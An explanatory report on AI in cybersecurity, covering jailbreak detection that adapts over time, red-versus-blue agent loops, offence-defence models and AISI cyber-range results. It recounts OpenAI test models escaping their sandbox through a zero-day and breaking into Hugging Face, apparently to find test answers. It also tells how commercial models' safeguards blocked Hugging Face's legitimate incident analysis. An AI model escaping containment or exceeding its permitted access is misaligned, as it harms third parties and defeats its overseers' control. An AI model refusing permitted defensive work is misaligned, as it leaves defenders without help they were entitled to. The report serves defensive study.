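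Much of the retrained filter's improvement came from the generated variations. Across both tests, it let through an average of about 1.3% of attacks when trained with them and 12% without them. A filter built from text patterns did well against the original strategies, but its performance dropped much more when the attacks changed.

Even the altered attacks were related to ones the defender had seen, so the experiment provides little evidence about a wholly new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who knew how the defender responds might design attacks to exploit that response.

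In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later followed real jailbreaks over a longer period, collecting 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In another comparison, which allowed one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

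After the first month, the detector's own classifications served as labels for the next round of training, which worked about as well as having people label everything. This works only if attacks change gradually. If the detector mistakes a completely new jailbreak for a harmless request, training on that label will teach it that such requests are harmless.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method, which looks at what a suspected jailbreak does. It separates the jailbreak from its original question, combines it with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and raised ten times as many false alarms as the first detector, but it caught some new kinds of jailbreak that the first had missed. Because of the extra false alarms, they suggest using it to alert human analysts, not to retrain the detector automatically.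 They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm for when a detector's training is out of date. The alarm monitors the stream of incoming attacks as well as individual messages, and goes off when the mix of attacks has changed enough to justify retraining or a closer look.

### Inventing the attacks first

A developer can also try to anticipate attacks by having an AI red team produce them. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets up a loop in which a red agent attacks a system, a blue agent uses the results to repair it, and the red agent attacks the repaired version.

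In one experiment on a pharmacy management program with ten known vulnerabilities, the blue agent fixed 90% of them within five rounds without breaking the program. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated instead of competing, up to 60% of the repairs stopped the attack only by disabling the service. The red agent's precise reports seem to have prevented such repairs in the competitive system, because they showed the blue agent what to change.

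The sample is small and comes from one program, and a result of nine out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Both agents also used the same language model, so both could miss a kind of flaw that the model tends to overlook.

The second experiment was a harder test of preparation. A red agent wrote jailbreaks, and a blue agent added rules to a filter. At first the filter stopped none of the red agent's newest attacks. By the fourth round it stopped 45% of them, still less than half. The average number of tries the red agent needed to succeed rose from 1.5 to about 11.

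On a public collection of jailbreak requests, the same filter stopped 96% before this training and 99% afterwards. The contrast with 0% and 45% is another example of the gap between static and adaptive evaluation. For the same reason, the 45% doesn't mean the loop is worse than Peng and colleagues' method, which was tested on variants of attacks it had just learned from rather than against an opponent working against its latest version.

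A developer can combine the two approaches by running such a loop before release and then retraining the filter on whatever still gets past it. How much can wait until after release depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers and the developer has time to interrupt. If a new jailbreak produces 500 harmful answers a day and the developer takes three days to block it, users will receive 1,500 of them. That may be tolerable if the answers are insults, but if they are instructions for making a weapon, one may be enough, and the person who received it no longer needs the jailbreak.

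## Whether AI tools help attackers or defenders more

The red and blue agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments used the same language model. Real attackers and defenders can often get much the same AI tools, and people disagree about which side gains more from them.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with preventing one. Scholars of war first applied the idea to invasions and often measured it as a ratio of spending. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1.

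Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, thinks that comparing costs alone is misleading. She would subtract each side's costs from what it stands to gain and compare the results. She also argues that the balance between attackers and defenders can be judged only for a particular kind of operation between particular opponents, because so much depends on each side's skills and organisation. In her view, attackers seem to have the advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and many defenders manage their systems badly.

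Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Breaking into a network can be cheap, but sabotaging particular machines takes knowledge of how they work, much of which engineers never write down. She concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. But both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent, so the high cost of an attack may not stop a determined attacker.

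Skilled labour accounted for most of the cost on both sides, so an AI tool that can do some of that labour cuts the largest expense for both attackers and defenders. On Slayton's account, the better organised side will benefit more.

### When both sides search faster

A ratio like 3:1 may change when both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a border wall. An attacker can march through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it.

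They model the search for zero-days in a similar way. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, and let *A* and *D* be the amounts of effort that the attacker and the defender put into searching, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw. If the two sides search independently, the average number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

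More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose there are 10 flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

The same thing happens in Anderson's example if AI makes every hour of testing more productive for both Paddy, the attacker, and Brian, the defender. The program has a million bugs, and Brian still works 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy.

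| How much faster both men search | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A hundredfold improvement is the worst case for Brian. With a thousandfold improvement, he finds nearly every vulnerability, and Paddy will probably have none left to use.

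Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect of automated tools is ambiguous. Faster searching may help attackers at first, but tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders. Reports of duplicate findings in 2026 suggest this overlap is growing. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a clear advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones.

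In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice it stays dangerous until someone fixes it on the machine under attack.

### Cheap failures and slow repairs

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, summarise why other researchers expect AI to favour attackers. Attackers need only one way in, and they can use a tool that usually fails because they can run it again. Defenders have to keep services running, so they must be more careful with repairs, which are also expensive and slow to roll out, especially in places like hospitals.

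Suppose an AI tool for breaking into systems works 5% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If a repair tool works 95% of the time, a defender who uses it on 100 flaws has only a 0.6% chance of getting every repair right. The defender can test the repairs and redo the bad ones, but this takes time that the attacker can use.

AI also reduces the work of choosing a victim. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes how attackers used to choose between studying a few organisations closely and attacking thousands indiscriminately. With AI, an attacker can study thousands fairly closely and pick the weakest.

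The Alliance, an industry body, models a network as many routes to a target, each with several barriers in a row. If there are *n* routes with *k* barriers each, and the attacker has an independent chance *b* of getting past any one barrier, the chance that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − *b*^*k*)^*n*

If an attacker has 100 routes, each with three barriers, and a 10% chance of passing each barrier, the overall chance of success is about 9.5%. If AI doubled the chance at each barrier to 20%, the overall chance would rise to about 55%. Adding a fourth barrier to every route would then lower it to 15%, while closing 90 routes instead would lower it to 8%. Closing routes is roughly what the Alliance recommends. It thinks defenders can't rely on patching flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and should put more effort into boundaries that remove routes altogether.

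Nobody can measure most of these quantities in a real network, as the Alliance acknowledges, and the barriers are unlikely to be independent.

### Inside knowledge and a head start

Defenders know things about their own systems that attackers have to discover. A software company has the source code, and, as Slayton points out, an organisation has complete access to its own computers while an attacker can reach only some of them. In *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) endorses a forecast by the security writer Daniel Miessler that this inside knowledge will eventually give defenders the advantage. Miessler expected attackers to be ahead for three to five years, because AI could not yet keep track of a whole company's systems. He expected less advanced defensive teams to wait much longer for the advantage.

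One example of what inside access can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud computing system. An ordinary user could have reached other users' work and data by combining five steps. AISI reports that one model found this route for less than £150, and that its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

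Developers can also give defenders a new model before everyone else gets it. How long this head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. The Decoder reports that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on AISI's 70 cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models had four to five months earlier. AISI put the gap at six to ten months in 2025 and warns that open-weight models may take longer to match more recent advances. The gap was wider when the models had to attack a whole simulated network.

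Four or five months would give a vendor the customary 90 days to fix a flaw and customers another month or two to install the patch, but it would be too little time to replace an old hospital system.

A third argument is that a program contains a limited number of flaws. In *Secure Everything*, the pseudonymous blogger xlr8harder calls the number of exploitable bugs "enormous but finite" and wants governments and industry to pay for a huge audit that would remove most of the ones that matter. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion after Anthropic's Mythos model found many bugs for it. Both describe the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where the defender has found nearly every flaw.

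The cost of auditing shared software is also spread across many users. If a browser company spends $1 million finding and fixing flaws, and 100 million people install the result, the protection costs one cent per person. But many weaknesses are particular to one organisation. The hole in AISI's cloud came from how the system was configured, so finding it didn't help anyone else. Every organisation has to look for such mistakes in its own network, or pay someone to do it.

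### A contest between AI agents

To test these arguments, Balassone and colleagues had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. They used a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which two teams receive identical computers with vulnerabilities. Each team had a red agent and a blue agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The blue agent had full administrator access to its own team's computer, while the red agent started with only the network address of the opponent's. Teams scored points for capturing hidden pieces of data, called flags, and for keeping their own services running.

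A match lasted 15 minutes. The researchers ran 23 of them, which gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

| Outcome | Teams that achieved it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red agent got into the opponent's computer | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Blue agent patched at least one vulnerability | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Patched, with services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Patched, with services fully available and no intruder | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

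When patching one vulnerability counted as success, defenders succeeded 54.3% of the time and attackers 28.3%, a difference larger than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.019). But more than half of the successful defenders lost points for availability, often because they had also changed settings that weren't vulnerable. When success also required full availability, defenders succeeded slightly less often than attackers, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

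Uptime also decided most of the matches that had a winner. Twelve matches were draws, and the winner captured more flags than the loser in only one of the other eleven.

Balassone and colleagues describe the results under the stricter standards as near parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. Under the strictest standard, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defensive advantage of about 4 percentage points to an attacking advantage of about 30.

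The strictest standard also excludes teams that stayed safe without patching anything. In the published match results, 18 teams, or 39%, had full availability and no intruder. Seven of them had patched a vulnerability, and the other 11 were safe because their opponents failed to get in. A real defender couldn't count on the same failure from an attacker with more than 15 minutes.

The time limit probably held back the red agents, because they had to break in, gain further permissions and then find the flags. The blue agents also avoided some of the usual difficulties of defence, because they could change one small computer immediately, without asking permission or waiting for customers to install an update. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

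Balassone and colleagues suggest that the blue agents did well at finding and patching flaws because language models are better at recognising familiar patterns than at inventing attacks. This resembles Tao's early view that AI was better at criticising than at building, but models have since become much better at inventing attacks.

### An AI intruder at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent system that got in through the software that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets.

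Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability after reducing their tendency to refuse such tasks. The test environment had no direct Internet access, but the models found and exploited a zero-day to get out. They then used stolen credentials and other zero-days to break into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the answers to the test there.

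AI helped Hugging Face as well. Its security team first noticed the intrusion by using language models to sort important alerts from the daily noise, which is one way to cope with the base-rate problem. AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events and worked out in hours what the intruder had done. The company says this would usually take days.

For that analysis, Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the commercial model came from a leading American AI company and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

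Xlr8harder concludes that such restrictions bind only defenders, because attackers will get around them. The incident shows that safeguards can get in a defender's way at a bad moment, but these attackers didn't have to get around them, since OpenAI had relaxed them for its test. It therefore provides little evidence about how much the same safeguards would slow down a criminal using a commercial model. Criminals can also use open-weight models, though these are somewhat less capable.

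Developers can reduce the problem by checking defenders' identities in advance and placing fewer restrictions on them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind after the intrusion. Hugging Face, which says it isn't arguing against safeguards, advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it.

The company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. An intruder that works through the weekend gains a lot if the security team is off.

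### Breaking into a hardened network

AISI tests how well models can attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had some access to them.

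The next test was much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face, failed every time.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for offices, administrators and research. The models had to gain administrator control of the research area's Windows machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

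Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. One set of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a stage the designers had meant them to complete.

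The test therefore measured something close to the worst case after an initial foothold. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

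A company could also use such a model to attack a copy of its own network every week. At $168 a run, this would cost less than $9,000 a year, but the company would then have up to 52 reports to deal with.

### Finding, fixing and deploying

Attackers and defenders both have to find flaws. An attacker then needs a way to exploit the flaw and at least one machine that is still vulnerable, while a defender has to write a repair that works and get it onto every machine that needs it. AI has made finding flaws much easier for both sides, so defenders are increasingly limited by the work of writing and installing repairs.

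Suppose a company's AI tools find 100 flaws a month and its engineers can fix 60. After a year, 480 known flaws remain. If better tools find 200 a month and the engineers still fix 60, the backlog after a year is 1,680. The company knows about more flaws but has fixed no more of them, and attackers with similar tools are likely to find some of the same ones. The Cloud Security Alliance says that AI changes a defender's position only if the defender can fix the flaws it finds.

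AI can also help fix vulnerabilities. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. Someone still has to check the results, because many of the blue agents' repairs in the contest between agents also damaged the services they were protecting. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a bank will still want to test a change before applying it to its payment system.

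Deploying patches is harder to automate because it depends on many separate organisations. In the example of Paddy and Brian, a thousandfold improvement in searching left Paddy with almost no bugs to exploit, but this assumed every bug Brian found was soon patched on the machine Paddy wanted to attack. If the patches for 10% of Brian's bugs never reach that machine, Paddy has about 100 bugs to choose from. Even if only 1% are missing, he has about 10, and he needs one. Better search tools help the defender in the end only where patches reach nearly every machine.

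In the spring, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates as AI exposed years of neglected flaws, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*. He advised them to turn on automatic updates where possible and to update internet-facing systems first. Some old systems can't be patched and will have to be replaced. By December, Haigh was advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day.

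Many organisations are much slower than this. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, the period its annual review covers. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that most successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and that even intruders linked to foreign states often got in because an available patch hadn't been installed in time. In the real attacks where the NCSC saw AI used, it had not enabled a new class of attack. The review concludes that finding and patching every flaw by hand can't keep up with AI, and that developers need to prevent whole classes of flaw instead.

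Patches don't close every route, either. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Two were attacks on applications and remote services that outsiders can reach, and patching often helps against these. The other two, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, can succeed on a fully patched network. AI makes convincing phishing messages easier to write, and auditing source code doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

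AI is also likely to help some defenders more than others. The NCSC expects well-funded organisations to gain the most from AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. A small charity can benefit from a browser company's audit by installing the resulting update, but it probably has nobody to study 17,000 log entries over a weekend.

Models can already break into a hardened network when nobody responds, so an attacker's main obstacle may now be a defender who notices and acts in time, rather than the difficulty of finding a flaw. Zero Energy didn't test this. At Hugging Face, the defenders noticed the intruder and shut it out, but only after it had spent a weekend moving through their systems.
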